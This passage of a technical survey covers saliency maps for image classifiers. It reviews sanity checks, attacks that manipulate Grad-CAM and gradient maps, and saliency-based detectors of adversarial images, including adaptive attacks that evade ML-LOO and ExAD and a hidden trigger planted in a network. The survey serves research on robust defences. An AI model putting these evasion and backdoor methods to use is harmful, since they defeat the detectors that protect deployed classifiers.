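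A one-layer example shows how a network's architecture alone can produce a plausible map. Suppose the network slides a 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter and on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the set of active units changes and the gradient changes with it. The map therefore outlines edges even if the filter is random.

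A method can pass or fail this check depending on how the maps are compared. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the input and multiply it by the input, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception were given random weights. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero when the signs were kept. Although Grad-CAM passed, its maps for Inception stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation when compared by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images. This is partly to be expected, because randomising the layers above the last convolutional layer leaves the feature maps intact and changes only their weights in the sum.

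A more basic objection, from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, is that a map of pure noise passes the parameter test. SSIM contains a covariance term that is close to zero for two unrelated noise patterns, so the test measures a large change. Plain gradients resemble noise in ReLU networks, which may partly explain their good result.

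Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't use it, so its score should be near zero whatever the upper weights are. In ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the originals, because skip connections carry the signal around that layer. When they instead blurred image regions in the order given by each map and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation easily beat plain gradients.

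Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to randomised weights, which supports the original result for gradient maps.

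Passing these tests is weak evidence for a method, and failing them is a reason to suspect it, but not proof that it is useless. The parameter test needs no training, so it is worth running on the actual network, with the same rescaling and treatment of signs that the defence will use.

### Shifting the input

A map should also not depend on arbitrary conventions for storing pixels. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that differ only in such a convention. One takes MNIST pixels between 0 and 1, and the other takes the same pixels minus 1, with its first-layer biases adjusted to compensate. Both have the same weights, give the same output for every digit and reach 98.3% accuracy.

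With a single pixel, the first network might be $f_1(x)=2x+1$ and the second $f_2(x)=2x+3$. A black pixel is encoded as 0 for the first and $-1$ for the second, so both output 1. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but the gradient times the input is 0 in the first and $-2$ in the second.

In the experiment, plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. When Kindermans and colleagues added a patterned image instead of subtracting a constant, they could make the pattern appear in the gradient-times-input map. SmoothGrad gets the same result as the method it averages, so it passes when applied to plain gradients. They did not test Grad-CAM, but it should pass, since the two networks have the same activations and derivatives from the first layer upwards.

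### Scores for regions the model cannot use

Grad-CAM can give positive scores to parts of an image that the model cannot use, even without an attacker or any change to the model. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most methods in the Grad-CAM family still gave that part positive scores.

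Grad-CAM can highlight cells the model doesn't use because it averages the derivatives across each channel. Suppose a channel has two cells, upper and lower, each with an activation of 4, and the later layers use only the upper one. The derivatives are 1 and 0, so the channel's weight is 0.5 and both cells score 2. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative, so the upper cell scores 4 and the lower cell scores 0.

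### Altered images with unchanged predictions

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small image changes that alter the saliency map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label, which an ordinary adversarial attack would change. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, and tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a reference image.

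Random noise that moved each pixel value up or down by 8 (out of 255) left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000, but the maps kept their overall shape. Deliberate changes of the same size disturbed the maps far more and could move their centre. In one case, they shifted the map's focus from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Maps for CIFAR-10 images were harder to manipulate than those for the larger ImageNet images.

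Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and altered images to produce saliency maps of their choice. For instance, they altered a photograph of a dog until its map matched that of a cat. They tried 100 images for each of six saliency methods on VGG-16. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the vector of output probabilities was around 0.001. Results were similar on three other architectures.

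Neither study attacked Grad-CAM. An attack on a map does not necessarily require the network's weights. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) changed maps for a ResNet and a vision transformer using only the predictions and the maps themselves. An attacker would not have those maps if a detector kept them private.

### Why a small step can change the map

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect with geometry. All images with the same score for a class form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. Moving along the surface keeps the score constant, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. On a circle of radius $r$, a step of length $d$ turns the perpendicular by $d/r$ radians. A step of 0.01 turns it by about 0.6 degrees if the radius is 1, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.01.

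For the normalised gradient $n$ at two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface, they prove that

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. $\beta$ is the parameter of softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. A ReLU network has kinks where the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee for it. The proof also assumes that the gradient does not become too small in the neighbourhood.

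Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar argument with the matrix of second derivatives, $H$. To a first approximation, a change $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by $H\delta$, and many tiny pixel changes can add up, much as they do in FGSM. Their simplest example, $S=g(w^\top x)$, shows only part of the effect, because its gradient is always a multiple of $w$. The map's magnitude can change, but rearranging its pattern takes a more complex network.

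Smoothing helps because it reduces curvature. Lowering the softplus parameter $\beta$ when computing the map, or adding more noise in SmoothGrad, restored the original maps of manipulated images. Dombrowski and colleagues then attacked the smoothed maps directly on 100 images, and the results matched the target maps less closely than when they attacked unsmoothed maps. The softplus method needs one backward pass, while they report that SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

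The definition of the smoothed model also shows how noise limits changes in the gradient. If the original score stays between $-F$ and $F$, the second derivative of the smoothed score in any direction is at most about $F/\sigma^2$. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ cuts this limit to a quarter, but the gradient can still change direction sharply where it is small.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a manipulated gradient map still correctly gives the network's sensitivity at the altered image. That sensitivity does differ from the one at the original image.

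### Altered models with unchanged predictions

The remaining experiments keep the image the same and change the network. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, added one channel to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The channel dominated the Grad-CAM sum but had almost no effect on the class scores. One version always produced a flat map, another always produced a smiley face, and a third produced a meaningless pattern that varied with the image. A fourth produced normal maps unless the image contained a particular sticker, which the map then highlighted. ImageNet accuracy was 71.59% for the original network and for all four altered ones.

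This manipulation of Grad-CAM works because a derivative measures how the score would change if a channel changed, even if no image can change that channel. A constant channel with a large weight has a large derivative, while a bias cancels its contribution to the score. Inspecting the architecture could reveal the additions. Viering and colleagues accept that Grad-CAM is useful for normally trained networks.

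Fine-tuning can redirect the maps without any such additions. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training three ImageNet networks with an extra penalty on the map. In "passive fooling" the penalty pushes the map towards uninformative places, such as the frame of the image. In "active fooling" it swaps the maps of two classes, here elephant and fire engine. The changes carried over to images outside the training set and often to other saliency methods. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, or 1 point when a correct answer anywhere in the top five guesses counted.

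*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why models that give the same scores on real images can have different input gradients. Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, so the data do not determine how the score changes in directions that lead out of that part. For example, if every image consists of two equally bright pixels, the models $x_1+x_2$ and $11x_1-9x_2$ agree on every image, but their gradients are $(1,1)$ and $(11,-9)$.

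If an attacker can change each pixel by $\epsilon$, the first model's score moves by at most $2\epsilon$ and the second's by up to $20\epsilon$. The difference between the two gradient maps therefore reflects a real difference in how the models respond to an attack. With Viering's constant channel, however, the map shows a dependence that no input can produce.

Grad-CAM can pass randomisation tests but fail tests with altered models because the two check different things. Randomisation tests check whether the map changes when the model's behaviour changes, while tests with altered models check whether the map stays the same when the behaviour does. An edge detector fails the first and passes the second because its output depends only on the image. Grad-CAM passes the first because it depends on the model's weights, but it fails the second because it also depends on features of the weights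 that don't affect the predictions.

### DiffGradCAM

Because a term added to every logit can change a logit map without changing any prediction, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) argues that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. DiffGradCAM, the method that Piland and colleagues propose, therefore replaces the class logit in Grad-CAM with

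$$\Delta^c=y^c-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c}y^j$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. They also tried subtracting the largest competing logit, or a smooth approximation to it, but on unaltered ImageNet networks only the version with the mean reproduced Grad-CAM's maps almost exactly.

To test it, they built a stronger form of passive fooling called Salience-Hoax Activation Maps (SHAMs). A SHAM is a false target map that is bright around the edges of the image and blank in the centre. In a 7 by 7 grid, 28 cells are bright. This makes the map about as spread out as those of networks trained with human annotations of important regions, so its spread alone does not show that it is false.

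Networks were first trained to tell real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal ones, such as printed photographs and textured contact lenses. Those trained towards the SHAM, the false target, scored 0.977, against 0.972 for those trained towards human annotations. Grad-CAM's maps followed the false target, but DiffGradCAM's did not.

The ImageNet experiment compared four networks' maps for 5,000 images before and after one epoch of fine-tuning with SHAMs. The table gives the mean squared difference between maps scaled from 0 to 1, so lower numbers mean more resistance. Both DiffGradCAM rows use the mean of the competing logits.

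| Map | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

DiffGradCAM changed much less than Grad-CAM on three of the networks and slightly more on ConvNeXt. Ordinary Grad-CAM++ did about as well as DiffGradCAM on the same three, so a method can get this resistance without comparing logits. Piland and colleagues do not report the ImageNet accuracy of the fine-tuned networks, and they did not try fine-tuning against DiffGradCAM, as an informed attacker would.

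DiffGradCAM also doesn't work on every altered model. It should cancel the extra channel in Viering's sticker version, because that channel adds the same amount to every logit. But the smiley version feeds its channel through hidden layers that affect each logit differently, so the logit differences still depend on that channel.

### Consequences for detectors and regularisers

Some maps, such as guided backpropagation, depend little on the model's weights. A detector that uses one works much like an image filter. It may catch attacks that leave visible texture, but it will probably miss those that show up only in the network's response. Such a map is also of little use in training, because a regulariser has to change the map by adjusting the weights, and the weights hardly affect it.

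If a saliency method fails the input-shift test, a detector's threshold depends on the pixel encoding, and a routine change in preprocessing could cause false alarms or missed attacks. In training, a penalty on gradient times input is zero at every black pixel when pixels range from 0 to 1, however steep the gradient there. Most of an MNIST image is black, and an attacker can brighten those pixels.

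Fragile maps cause false alarms because harmless noise reorders the top pixels. A detector for gradient maps should rely on the map's broad shape or on a smoothed version, and its designer should measure false alarms on noisy and compressed images as well as clean ones. Grad-CAM's scores for unused regions also cause false alarms, because a bright patch of background may have no influence on the label. An attacker could send many harmless images with manipulated maps until the operator raises the threshold, and then send real attacks. Missed attacks are the greater danger, since an attacker who can manipulate a map may also be able to change the label while keeping the map looking normal.

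A defender who trained the network has little reason to worry about altered models. But a downloaded network could contain a hidden trigger that shifts the map's highlighted area away from an adversarial patch, and a detector that looks for the patch in the map would miss it.

The main problem for saliency regularisers is that training can change a model's map without changing which pixels the model uses. Heo and colleagues trained networks to minimise the classification loss plus a weighted map penalty, which is the form a saliency regulariser takes. The maps moved and accuracy fell only slightly, but nothing in the loss required the networks to use different pixels. A network trained to keep its Grad-CAM map on the object could likewise move the map by shifting activations between cells of the last layer, because each cell draws on a wide area of the image. DiffGradCAM only prevents manipulation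 through a term shared by all logits. A penalty on input gradients is harder to satisfy without changing the model's behaviour, since a smaller loss gradient does mean a smaller first-order response at that image.

A direct check is to cover the background of the images and measure how often the network's predictions change, before and after training with the regulariser. If they change as often after training as before, the network still relies on the background, whatever its saliency map highlights.

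## Detecting adversarial images from the map alone

The simplest saliency detectors use an image's map to classify it as clean or adversarial, without rerunning the model on an edited copy. Most of them follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Classify the image and compute the saliency map for the predicted label.
2. Reduce the map to features. These can be a single number, such as the map's entropy, or the output of a second network trained on maps.
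3. Compare the features with those of clean images that the classifier gave the same label.
4. Flag the image if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The operator sets the threshold on clean images that were not used to build the detector. With 1,000 such images, a threshold that flags the ten highest scores gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each of ten classes would leave about 100 images per class, so a 1% rate would depend on a single image.

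A detector never has the clean original, so it has to compare an image's map with those of other images. *ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) raises this as an objection to Zhang and colleagues, who argued that attacking an image also changes its map. A map can change a lot and still look normal for the new label. Suppose an attack changes the label from "cat" to "dog" and the map's peak moves from the ears to the muzzle. If clean photographs of dogs also produce a peak at the muzzle, the detector can't identify the attack from the peak's location.

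### How far attacks move the map

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, compared Grad-CAM maps of the same images before and after an attack. They measured the squared difference and structural similarity between the two maps. The FGSM and PGD attacks had perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. Many maps changed substantially, but the amount depended on the attack.

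DeepFool changed the saliency maps least. This attack treats the classifier as linear near the image and looks for the smallest step across a decision boundary. It fooled every classifier in the study on every image, yet many of the saliency maps stayed almost the same. This is probably because such a small step hardly changes the feature maps, and the nearest label is often similar to the original and has similar channel weights.

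DeepFool also left many of the maps unchanged for Swin-T, a vision transformer in the same study, so adapting Grad-CAM to a transformer doesn't make the attack any more visible.

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, studied a residual network on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label stayed in the same region as before the attack, while the map for the true label became badly distorted. This makes detection harder, because a detector knows only the predicted label. Pixel-level maps became more diffuse. An attack that changed only a few pixels shifted the Grad-CAM map towards or away from those pixels.

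These observations come from a handful of example pictures. The pixel-level maps were made with guided backpropagation, which hardly depends on the network's weights, so some of their diffuseness may reflect the noise in the image. Even so, the results fit the expectation that Grad-CAM suits concentrated changes better than diffuse ones.

### Entropy

Yap, Xu and Prabhu, in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, reduce the gradient map to one number:

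$$Q=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels with value $i$. The entropy $Q$ is low when many pixels have the same value and high when the values vary. Computing it takes one backward pass and no training.

On ImageNet images and a small network called SqueezeNet, the average entropy was 15.27 for clean images and 15.46 after a targeted attack. After FGSM, it was 15.50 with a budget of 0.1 and 15.51 with a budget of 0.3. Average entropy was higher after every attack, but Yap and colleagues report neither detection rates nor how much entropy varies among clean images. If the standard deviation were 0.24 for both clean and attacked images, the largest gap would give an AUC of about 0.76, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about a quarter of the attacks.

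Entropy also has little room to rise. A 224-by-224-pixel map has 50,176 values, so its entropy cannot exceed about 15.6 bits, and clean maps are already close to that. Entropy ignores position too, so shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change it. Yap and colleagues describe attacked maps as more scattered across the image, but entropy can't measure that.

### Spread across layers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, use a different kind of map and a more informative statistic. They set one pixel value at a time to zero and record how much the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

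$$\phi(x)_i=f(x)_c-f(x_{(i)})_c$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ set to zero. This leave-one-out map requires rerunning the model, but only to compute the scores. The detector then measures the spread of the scores with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Adversarial images tend to have a wider spread. Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks push images into unstable regions near a decision boundary, where a single pixel matters more.

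This reasoning fails when the attack pushes the image well past the decision boundary. If the wrong label has a probability of 0.9999, masking one pixel barely changes that probability, so the spread is small. Middle layers may still respond strongly to individual pixels, so ML-LOO applies the same formula to units in those layers. This takes no extra model runs because the masked images have already passed through the network. A logistic regression, trained on clean and adversarial images, combines the spreads into one score.

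The table gives ML-LOO's results for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The last column is for a detector trained only on Carlini-Wagner attacks.

| Attack | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% | Detected at 5%, trained on Carlini-Wagner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| PGD | 0.999 | 96% | 98% | 48% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 82% | 99% | 14% |
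| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 96% | 96% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 82% | 91% |

These results are strong when the detector has trained on the attack it is tested on. But for JSMA, the detector misses more than half of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, despite an AUC of 0.981. In one of the other four combinations of dataset and network, the AUC for Carlini-Wagner was 0.958, but the detector caught only 7% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

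More worryingly, a detector trained on Carlini-Wagner examples caught only 14% of FGSM attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, even though FGSM is the simplest attack in the table. Detection also varied with the attack's confidence margin. After training on Carlini-Wagner examples with a range of margins, ML-LOO caught 94% of high-confidence attacks but only 21% of low-confidence ones at the same false-alarm rate. Three competing detectors that don't use saliency did even worse on the low-confidence attacks.

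Yang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which is rarer in this literature than it should be. They minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c_1L_{\text{CW}}+c_2L_{\text{DET}}$$

where $L_{\text{CW}}$ is the Carlini-Wagner term that changes the label and $L_{\text{DET}}$ penalises a detector score above the threshold. They set that threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. Against a detector that used only the standard deviation of the output-layer map, the attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on 93% of images. Against the multi-layer version with standard deviations, it succeeded on 52%, and against the multi-layer version with interquartile ranges, on 36%.

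The fall from 52% to 36% may come from a weakness in the attack. The interquartile range isn't differentiable, so the attack on that version minimised the standard deviation instead, and 22% of the resulting images failed to fool the detector. An attack designed around the interquartile range might do better. The average Euclidean size of a successful change did rise from 0.31 to 1.07, but that is still modest, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which many studies allow, gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74.

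The other drawback is the amount of computation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a full leave-one-out map takes about that many forward passes. A 224×224 colour photograph would take 49 times as many. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling the pixels instead.

Wang and Gong (2021), in *Adversarial example detection based on saliency map features*, also found hidden layers useful. The difference between the saliency maps of clean and adversarial images grew with each hidden layer, and their detector combines features from several of these maps. They report that it detects gradient-based, optimisation-based and black-box attacks about as well as the best detectors of the time. The maps were not normalised, so they kept their magnitude, which ML-LOO's spread also measures.

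### Detectors built on Grad-CAM

Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) began *NoiseCAM* by asking whether attacks change Grad-CAM maps more than ordinary noise does. Their detector first compresses the image, keeping 99% of its variation, and treats what this removes as noise. It then makes at least 50 harmless copies by adding Gaussian noise to the compressed image, with the same mean and standard deviation as the removed noise. If the original image's Grad-CAM map deviates more than the copies' maps do, the detector flags the image.

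This is a sensible control, because it gives each image its own reference and requires more than a reaction to noise, but Tan and colleagues found the method unreliable. Gaussian noise also changed VGG-16's maps, and the effect of an attack did not grow steadily with its strength. Perturbations scaled down to a quarter of their size changed the maps more than the same perturbations scaled up two or four times.

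Their second detector, NoiseCAM, subtracts one map from another in the third convolutional layer. Grad-CAM++ gives each channel a single weight $w_k$ for all positions, while a method called LayerCAM weights each position by its own positive derivative. NoiseCAM uses the difference:

$$M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\big(w_k-\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $g^k_{ij}$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to it. Suppose a channel's weight is 0.5. Where the derivative is also 0.5, the difference is zero and the activation is removed from the map. Where the derivative is 0, the activation keeps its full weight. The map therefore keeps activations from channels that matter for the label, but at positions that don't matter for it. A clustering algorithm then groups the highlighted points, and the detector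 flags the image if there are more than three clusters.

In the published examples, NoiseCAM's map was blank for a clean image and for one with Gaussian noise, but patterned for an adversarial image. The early layer helps because its grid has 112 by 112 cells for an image 224 pixels wide.

However, activations at positions the model doesn't use also make Grad-CAM highlight irrelevant parts of clean images, so an ordinary photograph could produce clusters too. NoiseCAM was more accurate overall than the deviation method but raised more false alarms. All the attacks came from one tool, DLFuzz, which searches for misclassified images while activating as many neurons as possible, and it produced adversarial examples for only 48% of the images. The control noise matched the perturbations in mean and standard deviation but not in spatial pattern, so NoiseCAM may react to any patterned disturbance,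 including the blocks left by JPEG compression.

Sim and Song (2025), in *A Generalized Framework for Adversarial Attack Detection and Prevention Using Grad-CAM*, compare the maps for two labels. The ordinary classifier supplies label A. For label B, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, first cleans the image, and a second classifier labels the result. Sim and Song trained these two networks together on clean images and on FGSM or PGD examples. The detector takes the ten highest-scoring pixels from the Grad-CAM map for each label and computes how well the two groups separate, using the silhouette coefficient:

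$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

For each pixel, $a$ is the average distance to the other pixels in its own group, and $b$ is the average distance to the pixels in the other group. A value near 1 means the groups are well separated. The detector flags any image with a value above 0.

On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 pixels, the detector's average accuracy over five attacks was 0.91 for MobileNetV2 and 0.93 for both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Its accuracy was also above 0.91 against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but the perturbation budget was 0.3, or about 76 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Changes that large are easy to detect. AutoAttack targeted only the classifier, so this was not an adaptive test.

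It is unclear how much Grad-CAM contributes to these results. As the method is described, both maps come from the same image, with only the label changed. If labels A and B agree, the maps are identical and the formula gives $-0.1$ for every pixel, so the detector can only flag an image when the labels disagree. Detection therefore depends mostly on the autoencoder and second classifier, and Grad-CAM can only keep some of those images from being flagged. Flagging every disagreement would catch at least as many attacks, perhaps with more false alarms, but Sim and Song don't report that comparison.

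The silhouette coefficient is also a poor measure of how far the map has moved. The last layer of these networks has a 7 by 7 grid, and after enlargement the ten brightest pixels usually cluster around one peak. Two such clusters separate almost completely even if their peaks are only a dozen pixels apart, less than half a grid cell. Most of the false alarms and missed attacks involved similar classes, such as cats and dogs or trucks and cars.

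### Training a detector on images and gradient maps

Zhang and colleagues stacked each image and its gradient map as separate channels and trained a network to distinguish clean pairs from adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 91% to 98% of adversarial images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 2% to 9% of clean ones. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it wrongly flagged 7% to 11% of clean images and caught 84% of Carlini-Wagner attacks.

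The results depend heavily on the size of the perturbations in the training set. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors at perturbation limits from 1 to 4, presumably in pixel values out of 255, and tested each detector at all four limits. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, a detector trained at 4 and tested at 1 had an accuracy of 0.58, barely better than guessing, while one trained at 1 and tested at 4 reached 0.91. Training sets for such detectors should therefore include small perturbations, especially since attackers have good reason to use the smallest change that works.

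They also described a detector that used only the classifier's first-layer features, with no saliency map. It caught about 99% of attacks, but an adaptive attack evaded it nearly every time. They argued for adding the map to resist such attacks, rather than to raise the detection rate. The attacker would have to keep the image and its gradient map consistent with each other. They stated that existing methods could not do this directly, but did not test the claim.

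To lower the detector's score, an attacker needs to know how the gradient map changes with the image, which means taking second derivatives. In a network with ReLU units these are zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack can't use them to change the map. An attacker can get around this by replacing ReLU with softplus, as Dombrowski and colleagues did to manipulate saliency maps a year after Zhang and colleagues published their detector.

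### ExAD

Vardhan and colleagues tried to make adaptive attacks harder by using several saliency methods at once. Their detector, ExAD, combines five:

- gradient times input;
- integrated gradients;
- guided backpropagation;
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels;
- pattern attribution, a variant of LRP that uses patterns learned from data in the backward pass.

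They also tried the plain gradient, but dropped it because its performance on validation images was "unacceptable". They did not include SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

ExAD uses a separate small network for each combination of class and saliency method, so with five methods, a ten-class dataset needs 50 networks. When the classifier labels an image "shirt", the five "shirt" networks each check one map, and ExAD flags the image if any map is judged abnormal. In one version, each network is a classifier trained on the maps of clean and adversarial images. In the other, each is an autoencoder trained only on the maps of clean images, which should reconstruct unusual maps poorly. Each autoencoder was allowed false alarms on at most 0.2% of validation maps, which limits the combined rate for the five to 1%.

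The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothing) and six attacks: JSMA, BIM, a variant of BIM with momentum, and the three versions of Carlini-Wagner. Both versions of ExAD detected every successful attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and at least 98% on CIFAR-10. The false-alarm rate was between 0.62% and 1.08%. Training the classifier version on a single Carlini-Wagner attack lowered its worst detection rate to 86%, a much smaller drop than ML-LOO's.

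These are the best figures of any detector that uses only saliency maps, but the tests were easier than they look, and they were small. Each attack had 100 test images, or fewer where some attempts failed. Detecting all 100 is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 97%.

The perturbations were also large. BIM and its momentum variant had a budget of 0.3. Vardhan and colleagues don't state the pixel scale, but the BIM changes on CIFAR-10 had an average Euclidean size of 6.1, which is consistent with pixels running from 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean size of at most 1.74. The $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner also seems to have been poorly tuned. It is meant to find the smallest Euclidean change, but its changes on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.86, compared with 1.19 for the version that minimises the $L_\infty$ norm. Size can't fully explain ExAD's results, however,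 because it also caught at least 99% of the smaller changes made by the $L_\infty$ version.

A more serious concern is the choice of target labels. Every attack targeted the next class, so on MNIST every false "5" was originally a 4. The networks that checked the maps for "5" only had to distinguish 5s from 4s. Several of the maps would make this easy, because gradient times input contains the image itself and guided backpropagation outlines its edges. A 4 that the classifier labels "5" may still look like a 4 in these maps, so ExAD may work partly as a second classifier that recognises the original object. Vardhan and colleagues observe that the abnormal maps seem to depend more on the image's original class than on the attack.

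That would still be a useful defence, but it would not show that saliency reveals the attack. It would also explain why the plain gradient did so badly, since a gradient map keeps much less of the image.

Harmless noise also remains a problem. Vardhan and colleagues added random noise to clean images and found that, as the noise increased, a smaller share of the images were both accepted by ExAD and labelled correctly by the classifier.

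### Attacking ExAD

The adaptive attack on ExAD starts from an image $x'$ that already fools the classifier. It then changes the image further, to $x''$, so that one of its five maps looks normal for the new label. For the target map $h^t_j$, it uses the map of a random clean image from that class, and it minimises

$$\|h_j(x'')-h_j^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x'')-f(x')\|^2$$

The first term makes the map for saliency method $j$ match the target, the second keeps the classifier's output the same, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Vardhan and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus to obtain the second derivatives.

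The attack usually defeated the network for the map it targeted. After an attack on gradient times input, for example, that method's own network caught only 19% of the images. The other four networks still caught most of them, so the ensemble as a whole held up well. These are averages over the three datasets:

| Saliency method under attack | Detected by ExAD |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 99.67% |
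| Gradient times input | 98.94% |
| Guided backpropagation | 91.55% |
| LRP | 90.11% |
| Pattern attribution | 88.61% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, attacking pattern attribution reduced the detection rate to 80.67%.

The five methods fall into two families. Attacking LRP also lowered the guided-backpropagation network's detection rate to 18%, and attacking either integrated gradients or gradient times input similarly lowered the detection rate of the other's network. But attacks on those two methods left the detection rates of the other three networks above 85%. An attacker may therefore need to fool only one method from each family, though Vardhan and colleagues report no such attack.

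They tried to attack all five saliency methods at once, but the optimisation failed. Using one target map for every method worked no better than attacking a single method. When each method had its own target, the map term hardly decreased, and the computation often ran out of memory. Each method also needed its own settings, such as the learning rate. These results show that attacking all five together takes effort, but they don't show that it is impossible.

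The attack is also harder than necessary because it tries to make an image reproduce the map of one particular clean image. An image evades ExAD if the networks accept its five maps, and they would accept many different maps. An attack that minimised the networks' scores directly, as the one on ML-LOO did, would be much less constrained. The detection rates in the table are therefore best read as upper limits.

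### Conflicting results for gradient maps

*Model-based Saliency for the Detection of Adversarial Examples* reports that gradient-based saliency maps fail to capture the shift in salient features that an attack causes, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. It instead uses a separate model trained to produce the maps. Gu and Tresp had also found that maps from most methods looked the same before and after an attack.

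The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues never tested the gradient map alone. Their network also received the image, and the detector with first-layer features and no map did at least as well on unaware attacks. ExAD is not strong evidence for the other side, because Vardhan and colleagues tested the plain gradient, rejected it, and kept two methods that multiply the gradient by pixel values, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The entropy results of Yap and colleagues suggest that gradient maps change on average, but not that the change is large enough to identify individual adversarial images.

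On balance, the negative finding is more convincing for plain gradient maps, but it doesn't extend to every saliency map. ML-LOO uses neither gradients nor a network that could recognise the original object, yet it separates familiar attacks from clean images very well. For detectors that do use a trained network, a simple comparison is missing. Training the same network on images alone, on maps alone and on both, with small perturbations and random target labels, would show how much the map adds.

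## Editing the image where the map points and running the model again

Some detectors use a saliency map to choose a region of the image, then emphasise, remove or move that region and run the classifier again. They use the classifier's new output to decide whether to flag the image. The map doesn't need to look abnormal, as long as it highlights the part of the image that the attack relies on.

The results of such detectors are easy to misread because almost any edit can change the label a model gives an adversarial image. An attack designed to make the smallest change that fools the model leaves the image just past a decision boundary, and a slight blur or shift in brightness may move it back across. Testing whether the map helps requires comparing the guided edit with an equally strong edit made without the map.

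### Emphasising the region

Ye and colleagues compute the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label, add it to the image with a weight $\theta$, and classify the result. If the label changes, they flag the image as adversarial. They expect the map of a clean photograph to lie on the main subject, so emphasising that region should not change the label. But the map of an attacked image highlights whatever supports the wrong label, so emphasising that region could equally strengthen that label.

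Their experiments also include two edits that don't use the map. Colour reversal swaps the red and blue channels. Mean subtraction subtracts each colour channel's average over the training images, which changes the brightness but not the outlines. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs flagged when VGG-16 is the classifier. A weight of 0 means the map was not used.

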